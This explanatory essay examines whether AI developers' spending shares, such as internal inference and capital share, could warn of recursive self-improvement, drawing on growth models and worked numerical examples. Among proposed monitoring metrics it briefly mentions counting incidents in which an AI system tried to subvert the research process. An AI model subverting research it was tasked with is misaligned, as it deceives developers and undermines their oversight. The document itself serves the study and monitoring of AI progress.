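# Rising self-improvement spending as an early warning of recursive self-improvement in AI

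## What the self-improvement spending share is

The self-improvement spending share is the fraction of an organization's computing power or money that goes into improving its own AI models. At a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which builds models and sells access to them, the share describes how management divides resources between making the next model and everything else, mainly running the current one for customers. People who study AI progress are interested in the share because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. If better AI makes that research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress could speed up a great deal in a short time. Running AI systems that do research costs money, so a developer's accounts might show signs that it is entering such a loop. The usefulness of those signs depends partly on which fraction is measured, since there are several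 and they can give different results.

### Where an AI developer's money goes

Much of the money buys compute, meaning time on specialized chips that the company owns or rents from a cloud provider. Companies use compute to train models and run the finished ones (inference), but also for research that popular accounts mostly leave out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe how a developer runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data (training material that models produce), tests which ideas work, and trains some models it never releases, all before the final training run that produces the released model. At the three companies they examined, final runs took roughly a tenth to a quarter of research compute spending. Experiment compute is the compute used to test ideas before the final run.

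A developer also pays research staff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides them roughly into scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, and engineers, who write and debug code, monitor runs and build datasets. The developer also pays for inference, both to serve customers and to run models for its own researchers, who delegate coding and a growing range of other tasks to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own). The rest of its spending goes to sales, lawyers, offices and other overhead.

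The line between these categories can be unclear. Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 compute spending listed "training" and "research" separately, but the research group Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI distinguished them, so it combined them in its breakdown.

Inference is even harder to classify. When a model writes synthetic data, or practices on problems during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the chips are running a model, but that model isn't doing research. Toner and colleagues report an anecdote about an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to build around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Building the environments is research work that a person would otherwise have done, while the practice that models later do in them is training. A sensible rule is to count running a model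 as internal inference only when the model does research work, and to count data generation and practice as training. Accountants who applied this rule in good faith could still disagree about models that grade other models' answers, a job that once needed human judgment and that developers now automate on a massive scale.

### Recursive self-improvement, and why it should cost money

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The term recursive self-improvement came later, and writers disagree about what it means. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster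 than exponential, and some only for improvement without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest definition, a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says no such system exists yet.

The broad sense of recursive self-improvement is more useful for reading financial accounts. In this sense, AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn contribute more, and the open question is how strong this loop is. A weak version already exists wherever engineers at an AI company use its models to write code.

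In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dropped the term and wrote instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds human labor or compute. Roughly, this requires each gain in AI to raise the rate of further gains more than proportionally. Their analysis contradicts Good's "unquestionably", because progress could slow even with machines doing all of the research, if new ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

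A software intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes years of advances compressed into months or less. It focuses on software because developers can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires manufacturing and construction that usually take years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines the software explosion as self-sustaining acceleration with the stock of compute and the number of human researchers both fixed.

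Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Companies record spending on human researchers as salaries and spending on AI agents as compute bills. Anthropic says that in its own work, writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they still use compute.

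In one example, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. This is weak evidence that agents can replace a research team, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. But it is a good illustration of how research spending that would have been recorded as salaries can be recorded as compute instead.

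This spending could become large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, and if running costs are similar to today's, a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. A developer that expected this of its next model would have a strong reason to shift chips to running it internally.

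### Four versions of the share

A hypothetical company spends $10 billion in a year. It spends $3 billion running models for customers, $4 billion on experiments and training runs, $0.5 billion running models that do research work inside the company, $1.5 billion on research staff, and $1 billion on everything else. Its research spending is therefore $6 billion, of which $4.5 billion is compute.

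The next year, demand for the company's products surges and its budget doubles to $20 billion. Serving customers now costs $10 billion. Spending on experiments and training rises to $5 billion, on internal inference to $1.2 billion and on research staff to $1.8 billion. Together these bring research spending to $8 billion, a third more than the year before. The remaining $2 billion covers everything else.

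| Measure | What it divides by what | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share of total spending | Research compute and research staff, by all spending | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| Compute share of research spending, or capital share | Research compute, by all research spending | 4.5 ÷ 6 = 75% | 6.2 ÷ 8 = 77.5% |
| Internal inference share | Running models that do research work, by all research spending | 0.5 ÷ 6 = 8.3% | 1.2 ÷ 8 = 15% |
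| Internal-to-external inference ratio | Running models for the company's own research, by running them for customers | 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17 | 1.2 ÷ 10 = 0.12 |

Two of the measures rise and two fall. An outsider who saw only the research share would conclude that the company had turned from research toward commerce, while someone who saw the internal inference share would conclude that AI labor's share of the research budget had nearly doubled. Both would be right, because the two shares measure different things. The research share of total spending measures how much the company invests in future models at the expense of its present business. It falls whenever sales grow faster than research, however automated the research has become. The compute share measures the balance between machines and people within the research budget. It barely changes here because experiments and training take up far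 more of the budget than internal inference, so even a 140% rise in spending on AI labor adds little to the total.

The internal inference share comes closest to measuring research automation, the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and engineering. It also has the least public data. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the data on each input to AI research and listed no available data on inference compute as a share of research spending. The share also depends on the denominator. If the denominator is research compute alone instead of all research spending, the company's internal inference share is 11% in the first year and 19% in the second.

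The internal-to-external ratio doesn't change when a company grows and all its inference grows in proportion. In the example, internal inference more than doubles, but the ratio falls because customers' use more than triples, so the fall is not evidence that automation has reversed.

None of the four measures captures who chose the experiments, so a company could hand the direction of its research to AI agents with little change in its spending figures. The invented company's accounts would show the same $4 billion for experiments and training even if agents had designed every experiment. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI, as a sign of how far a company's leaders trust their agents' research judgment.

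### Two metrics a company could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and development (R&D) and its effects. They include benchmark tests, staff surveys and counts of incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research process. Two of the fourteen concern spending.

One metric is the distribution of compute usage. A company would report how many arithmetic operations go to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to internal inference such as coding and research agents, and to serving customers. A shift toward internal inference, especially relative to external use, could indicate more automation. The internal-to-external ratio is the compute used for internal inference divided by the compute used to serve customers.

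The other is the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the compute share under a different name:

capital share (%) = 100 × compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending (labor, compute and other costs)

The reasoning is that as AI systems take over work that people used to do, spending should shift from labor to compute. Chan and colleagues also mention a broader variant, from the economist Phil Trammell, that covers the whole supply chain. An AI company's ordinary capital share could approach 100% while people still built its chips and ran its power plants. Trammell's version would measure how far AI research could sustain itself with no human labor anywhere in the supply chain.

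The authors rate how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive it would be to disclose, and they list its weaknesses.

| | Distribution of compute usage | Capital share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Moderate to high | High |
| Sensitivity | High | Moderate |
| Stated limitations | Efficiency gains, market conditions and investors' demands also shift compute; companies may sort their uses differently | Ambiguity: bigger training runs, changes in compute prices or plain waste can also raise it |

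The capital share is easy to calculate because companies already keep R&D accounts for budgeting and tax, and separating compute from labor is ordinary bookkeeping. Disclosing it also reveals little beyond the basic structure of the budget. Compute usage would reveal more about automation, but it is harder to measure and companies have more reason to keep it private. Companies already track their chips closely, but someone has to build a system that labels each job. A competitor could use the results to learn how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute used for their main training runs.

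The capital share is seriously ambiguous, as the invented company shows. If the company had added a $2 billion training run in the first year and changed nothing else, its compute share would have risen from 75% to 81% with no additional automation, while its internal inference share would have fallen from 8.3% to 6.3%. If instead the price of compute had halved and the company had kept its chips doing the same work, the compute share would have dropped to 60%. Changes this large could easily hide the effect of automation, which was a couple of percentage points in the example's second year.

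Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which would at least show whether the extra money went to training or to inference. But one metric measures money and the other measures operations, and the number of operations a dollar buys differs between activities. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of waiting time, failed jobs and debugging, so a dollar spent on experiments can buy fewer operations. A company that spends 80% of its research compute budget on experiments may use well under 80% of its research operations on them.

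Efficiency gains are a more basic problem. If engineers halve the cost of running the company's agents, the same agents can do the same research for $0.25 billion instead of $0.5 billion. Both inference measures then fall, although AI does as much of the work as before. Whether the company keeps the saving or runs twice as many agents is a strategic decision, and neither metric shows the reason for it.

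### What a leading indicator must do

Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before an event, coincident if it moves with the event, and lagging if it moves afterwards. Permits for new houses lead construction, for instance, because builders need a permit before they can dig. The labels make sense only relative to a particular event, and for the spending share there are at least two candidates: the moment when AI systems become able to do a large part of AI research, and the moment when AI progress speeds up as a result.

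To be useful as a warning, the indicator has to move early enough for people to act, and they have to see the figure in time. It also has to give few false alarms, or its readers will learn to ignore it. Annual accounts are slow. A jump in internal inference in February would reach their readers more than a year later, averaged with the other eleven months. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if research kept yielding returns at the rates that historical data suggest and no other bottleneck emerged. On that timetable, most of the acceleration could be over before an annual figure arrived.

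Spending almost has to lag behind what AI systems can do. Toner and colleagues say that benchmarks can lead because capabilities precede adoption, and they class information from inside companies, including the distribution of R&D spending, as a lagging indicator. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that many of their own metrics record automation that has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well as people, at the same cost, from research that AI actually does, and note that slow adoption or regulation could keep people in the job after machines can do it. That delay could be long, and the internal inference share might hardly move during it.

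It is less certain whether the share rises before or after AI progress speeds up, because a company has to pay for its automated researchers before they can discover anything. Companies also budget ahead, since large training runs need months of planning and dedicated reservations of hardware. Toner and colleagues value the distribution of spending partly because it could reveal how much companies expect AI systems to contribute. A company's plan for next year's internal inference could therefore show a rise before progress speeds up, even if its accounts for last year show one only afterward, but such plans are among companies' most closely guarded information.

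## How growth models link the share to the feedback loop

Economic growth models connect what a company pays for AI labor, which its accounts record, to what that labor achieves, which the feedback loop depends on. Cunningham and colleagues do this most explicitly. In their model, the internal inference share helps determine whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. This link holds only if a developer spends its research money in the most productive way, which is a strong assumption.

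### Three numbers that must multiply to more than one

The model follows algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, for example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the company's research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. Each of these links has a number:

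- The capability response is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
- The research response is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

Acceleration sustains itself if

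return to research × research response × capability response > 1

The threshold is one because the product is the further percentage gain in efficiency that a 1% gain makes possible. When the product is above one, each gain makes a larger one possible, and when it is below one, the growth rate falls.

The return to research depends on how much harder discovery gets as efficiency rises and on how much extra effort increases discovery. For growth to hold steady, yearly discovery must rise 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency. Suppose the gain itself brings only 0.4% more discovery because the easy ideas are gone. Extra research effort must then supply the other 0.6%. If 1% more effort yields 0.6% more discovery, effort must grow as fast as efficiency, and the return is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one.

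As long as algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, researchers can calculate the return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, without measuring the two forces separately. This method fails once progress starts to accelerate, when people would most want to know the return.

### Why a spending share can stand in for the research response

The research response is the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers have little idea how a model's capability turns into useful research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating this response from the company's budget.

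Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest cost. It can spend money on human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute to run AI researchers. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. If a dollar of inference added more than a dollar of salaries, the company could shift money from salaries to inference and get the same research for less.

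Call the amount of research effort that the last dollar adds *m*. Buying 1% more of an input costs 1% of what the company already spends on it, so

extra research effort = *m* × 1% × spending on that input

Suppose also that 1% more of every input gives 1% more research effort. The extra amounts then add up to 1% of all research effort, which means that *m* × total research spending equals total research effort. Dividing the extra effort from one input by the total gives

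elasticity of research effort to an input = spending on that input ÷ total research spending

For example, the invented company spent $8 billion on research in its second year, of which $1.2 billion, or 15%, went to internal inference. Spending 1% more on every input would have cost $80 million and produced 1% more research effort. Spending 1% more on inference alone would have cost $12 million. If an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort wherever it is spent, that $12 million buys 0.15% more effort, so the elasticity is 0.15, the same as inference's share of spending.

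This gives the value of more AI labor, while the loop depends on better AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues bridge the gap by treating a more capable model as equivalent to extra copies of the old one:

effective AI researchers = inference compute × capability^gamma

Gamma is the value of better AI relative to more AI. With a gamma of 0.3, a 1% gain in capability is worth as much as 0.3% more inference compute. It follows that

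research response = gamma × internal inference share

A developer that spends almost nothing on internal inference therefore has a weak feedback loop, however good its models are, because it uses too little AI labor for an improvement in that labor to matter. Doubling the share doubles the strength of the loop if the other numbers stay the same. Strictly, the share's denominator includes only inputs to research effort and excludes the final training run, which enters the growth model separately. Final runs take a minority of research compute, so excluding them changes the share only modestly.

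### The calibration

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so each additional index point represents the same proportional gain.

The estimated return to research is about one, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff numbers and experiment compute at the leading companies. To combine these inputs, the authors weight the growth rate of each input by that input's share of spending, so the internal inference share enters the calculation a second time. They assume this share is still small enough to ignore. If it isn't, OpenAI's report of a hundredfold rise in one form of internal inference would mean research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and the return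 would be lower.

The capability response of about 6.5 comes from the historical relation between models' index scores and their training compute, in which ten times the compute goes with about 15 more points. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is assumed to have the same effect.

With a return of one and a capability response of 6.5, the research response has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

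The evidence suggests a smaller gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain over that range is about 9% per point, compounded.

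The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from engineers' own estimates, and making people faster at their tasks raises total research effort by less, since research also needs compute. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response has been rising. Their estimate also predates METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. Cotra (2026) infers from that investigation, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that AI is already speeding up progress there dramatically.

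The calibration gives weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, and very little about how far below. In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### The spending share that would satisfy the condition

Cunningham and colleagues don't convert their 15% figure into a spending share. The shares that follow come from dividing that figure by gamma.

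The paper puts gamma between 0.15 and 0.3, based on its reading of older research on how far running a model for longer can replace training a bigger one. Self-sustaining acceleration needs a loop strength above one. With gamma at 0.3, the internal inference share would have to reach 0.154 ÷ 0.3, or about 51%, for that to happen. With gamma at 0.15, it would have to reach 103%, so no share would be enough. The invented company's 15% share gives a loop strength of 0.29 with the higher gamma and 0.15 with the lower one.

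The answer also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 2.5-fold and 3-fold a year for frontier-scale pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for all stages together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts the gain at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and describes existing estimates as incredibly uncertain. In every case in the table below, research inputs triple each year.

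| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point | Share needed if gamma is 0.3 | Share needed if gamma is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 61% | No share suffices |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 51% | No share suffices |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 45% | 90% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% | 24% | 49% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the required gain falls to 7.3% per point, and the 9% estimate exceeds that threshold. The same evidence about Anthropic's engineers would then suggest that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. An alarm set at any particular share, such as 50%, would have little basis because estimates of the inputs differ so much. A rise in the share would still mean a stronger feedback loop if gamma and the other numbers held steady.

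The calibration also seems inconsistent. If the research response is 9% per point, the formula implies an internal inference share of 30% with gamma at 0.3 and 60% with gamma at 0.15. Yet the authors think the share is still low compared with the shares of staff and experiment compute, so either the formula or at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

If the engineers exaggerated, that could explain much of the gap. A share of 15% would correspond to a total gain of 1.4 to 2 times over the 16 points, instead of four times. That happens to match the range technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey, although the 15% is invented and the survey asked about people's own productivity. The estimate of gamma could also be too low. The authors warn that it is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. With a 15% share, gamma would have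 to be nearly 0.6 to produce the 9% response.

The formula could be wrong, because it treats a better model as equivalent to extra copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects to this assumption in older growth models. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a new model can do tasks that no number of old ones could do, research effort can jump while spending on inference is still small. The share would then understate the strength of the loop and falsely reassure anyone watching it for a warning.

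### When budgets don't match what inputs produce

The remaining explanation is that AI companies don't minimize costs. The derivation holds only if the last dollar spent on each input is equally productive, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

Suppose that doubling a company's researchers would raise its research output by 50%, and doubling its research compute would raise it by 20%. These guesses correspond to elasticities of about 0.58 and 0.26, so a cost-minimizing company would spend about $2.20 on staff for every dollar of compute. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, or 70 cents on staff for every dollar of compute. If these guesses were right, OpenAI's ratio of staff to compute spending would be about a third of the cost-minimizing ratio.

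A sensible company could end up with such a budget. It can hire only as fast as it can train and manage new people. It pays researchers partly in stock, which is hard to value and may not appear in a salary figure. It has to order chips long before it knows how useful they will be, and it may hold extra chips to serve future customers or run future AI researchers. The budget then reflects constraints and long-term plans as well as what each input adds today.

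Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending shares still show what a developer believes about its inputs. A developer that moves money from salaries to internal inference presumably expects the inference to do more for its research, and it has better information than outsiders.

This is a reasonable defense of watching the share, but it doesn't justify calculating a threshold. Managers' beliefs can be wrong, especially when the tools change every few months. A company will spend too little on its models if it underrates them and too much if it overrates them. If a shortage of chips or managers keeps the budget from changing, the share doesn't even reflect what managers believe.

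One of the paper's data requests would help test the assumption by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If their answers implied elasticities very different from the spending shares, outsiders would know not to infer the elasticities from the shares. Managers would be guessing, so the paper describes giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute as preferable but expensive.

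### The older test: returns above one

Before this paper, the debate mostly focused on a single parameter, *r*, the returns to research effort. If doubling research inputs doubles algorithmic efficiency, *r* is one, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is two. This is the same quantity as the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

Economists had long used the approach for whole economies, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes work applying it to several kinds of software, including computer chess. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI has already taken over all AI research. Better algorithms then let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. In the simplest version of this argument, the product of the other two links is one,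 so progress accelerates whenever *r* is above one.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research input and compared its growth with estimates of how fast algorithms had improved. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that full automation would set off an intelligence explosion.

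Ho and Whitfill are cautious about the result, with good reason. The uncertainty ranges include values below one. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. To measure output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress.

They also tried a second method, using growth in OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. To combine the two inputs, they needed the elasticity of research to compute, which they took from compute's share of research spending by the same cost-minimizing argument. OpenAI's budget figures put that share at 59%. Adjusting for stock pay and non-research staff raised it to about 75%, so they settled on 67%. With their inputs, *r* is about 0.96, just under the threshold.

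The compute share has a second and larger effect. Automation replaces the people in the research budget, but it doesn't supply more chips for experiments. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, a growing AI workforce expands only the remaining third, so a third of *r*, rather than *r* itself, has to exceed one. Ho and Whitfill point out that this pushes all their estimates below one, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.63.

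A high compute share is therefore evidence against an explosion if the compute goes to experiments, and evidence for one if it goes to running AI researchers. Because the total doesn't show which, Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. They describe those data as necessary for estimating *r*.

The cut to one third also depends on how well extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got contradictory answers from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The simplest version of the older test may also understate the value of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that a 1% gain in efficiency is equivalent to having between 1% and 2% more AI researchers. Multiplying the top of that range by an *r* of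 1.9 and an AI labor share of one third gives about 1.2, which is enough to pass the test.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's October 2026 model replaces the single test with two, one for each way AI progress feeds back into research. The first is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The second is efficiency, or how much research a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks. Each has its own return, and an explosion requires both returns to be above one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks.

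For capability, he used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. He estimated a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with ranges that extend well below one. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases.

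The largest source of uncertainty about the outcome is how fast efficiency is improving. A similar disagreement moves the implied spending share from 51% to 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

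Tadepalli's conditions, which don't include a spending share, describe where progress is heading in the long run, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes the strength of the loop with today's mix of people and machines. A developer with a small internal inference share could fail the second condition today and still be heading toward an explosion as its models take over more tasks. A low share is therefore poor evidence that an explosion won't happen later.

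His model leaves out experiment and training compute, the bottleneck that cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates by two thirds, so 49% is probably too high if experiments are hard to do without. He also notes that his approach needs more assumptions about how research works than Cunningham and colleagues' does, but makes better use of historical data.

### After the threshold

Even if the product passed one, an unlimited explosion would not necessarily follow, because the three numbers can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that ends when the parts it helps less become the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a limit. If chips run a piece of code at 50% of their maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

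The returns to spending on AI labor may also fall quickly. In a METR experiment that the paper describes, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their gains leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labor continued to produce gains. That result comes from a single agent run on one task, but if it is typical, a company that raises its internal inference share far enough will soon get very little from the additional spending.

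Training compute is another possible limit. Research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) indicates that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some of the gains may therefore have depended on ever larger runs and would shrink if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they were preparing for large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other methods.

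The calibration is too cautious in one respect, because it holds compute fixed. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop along with feedback between different fields of research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. A developer accelerating mainly through the economic loop could show a flat or falling research share of total spending.

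The infinity in such results comes from the equations, and nobody expects it to happen literally. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Growth can only reach infinity that way if the time needed to go around the loop once shrinks toward zero, and large training runs can now take three months or more. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the loop.

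## Whether automation should raise or lower the share

A company's internal inference share can fall while AI takes over more of its research. When AI labor gets cheaper, the company buys more of it but pays less for each unit, so its total spending on AI labor can rise or fall. Which happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another.

### When AI labor gets cheaper

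Suppose a company can buy research work from people or from AI systems. The elasticity of substitution between the two is the percentage by which the ratio of AI labor to human labor rises when the relative price of AI labor falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, they are substitutes, and a price cut shifts so much work to AI that spending on it rises relative to salaries. If it is below one, they are complements, and spending on AI falls relative to salaries because the shift toward AI labor is too small to offset the lower price.

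Economists often assume that the elasticity is the same at every price. For a company that minimizes its costs, this gives

spending on AI labor ÷ spending on human labor = constant × (price of AI labor ÷ price of human labor)^(1 − elasticity)

The price here is the cost of a given amount of research work. It falls when chips get cheaper or when a better model finishes the work in fewer attempts.

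If AI labor becomes ten times cheaper and wages don't change, the price ratio falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is −1, so the spending ratio rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 0.5, so the spending ratio falls to about a third.

In its second year, the hypothetical company described earlier spent $8 billion on research, including $1.2 billion on internal inference and $1.8 billion on research staff. The table shows how it would divide the same $3 billion between the two after the price cut, with the rest of its research budget unchanged.

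| | Internal inference | Research staff | Internal inference share | Amount of AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 15% | 1 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 6.5% | 4.3 times as much |
| After, elasticity 1 | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 15% | 10 times as much |
| After, elasticity 2 | $2.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 33% | 22 times as much |

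At an elasticity of 0.5, the company uses more than four times as much AI labor as before, but its accounts make it look as if it is automating less.

The elasticity inside AI companies is unknown. Tadepalli's model used 0.61, which came from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and he considered a range from zero to 0.83. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, which draw on how capital and labor replace each other across the economy. At any of these values, all below one, cheaper AI labor alone would lower the share. But these values are weak evidence about AI research, since an AI agent can replace a programmer far more directly than a machine tool replaces a machinist.

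### When AI learns new tasks

If the elasticity is below one, the formula can't describe the whole history of AI labor with a fixed constant. It would imply that companies spent nearly their whole research labor budget on AI when AI labor was extremely expensive, but they spent almost nothing on it because AI couldn't do the work. The constant has to change as AI becomes able to do more tasks.

Tadepalli's model includes this change. He doesn't discuss spending shares, but if the company minimizes its costs, his model implies

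AI spending ÷ human spending = (share of tasks AI can do ÷ share only people can do) × (price ratio)^(1 − elasticity)

With his elasticity of 0.61, a tenfold price cut reduces the spending ratio to 41% of its old value. If a company's AI could do half of its research tasks, it would have to become able to do 71% of them to offset this drop.

On his baseline figures, AI is gaining tasks faster than that. Each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the tasks that only people can do. Without extra training compute, better software would shrink the human-only share by about 69% a year, enough to at least triple the spending ratio. Over the same year, AI labor would become about 2.5 times more efficient, which would cut the ratio by 30%. Together, these effects would roughly double spending on AI labor relative to salaries each year. The estimate depends on METR's test tasks resembling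 real research, but many are tidier than the problems researchers face.

Even if the spending ratio does rise, that is weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. In Tadepalli's model, spending on AI labor eventually grows faster than spending on salaries whenever the return for capability is larger than the return for efficiency, which was true in 80% of his simulations. An explosion needs both returns to be above one. The ratio can therefore rise because capability is improving quickly, but also because efficiency is improving too slowly for an explosion. His published totals imply that an explosion followed in between 45% and 54% of the simulations where the ratio rose, compared with 49% of all simulations.

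### Experiments compete for the same money

Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the compute used for experiments. Including it adds another elasticity of substitution, between research labor (human or AI) and experiments. If labor can replace experiments, for example by designing fewer and better ones, a company with cheap AI researchers will use more of those researchers and spend less on experiments. If every new idea needs a test, cheap researchers will produce ideas faster than the company can test them, and the next dollar is better spent on experiments.

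Suppose AI has replaced all research staff at the invented company. The company spends $3 billion on internal inference and $5 billion on experiments, counting all its training compute as experiment compute, so its internal inference share is 37.5%. AI labor then becomes ten times cheaper while the price of an experiment stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is 2, the internal inference share rises to 86%. If it is 0.5, the share falls to 16% as the company shifts $1.7 billion from AI labor to experiments.

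The compute share stays at 100% in both cases.

### Evidence from four developers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity between research compute and human researchers from companies' past behavior. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs should use more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so they counted only people as labor.

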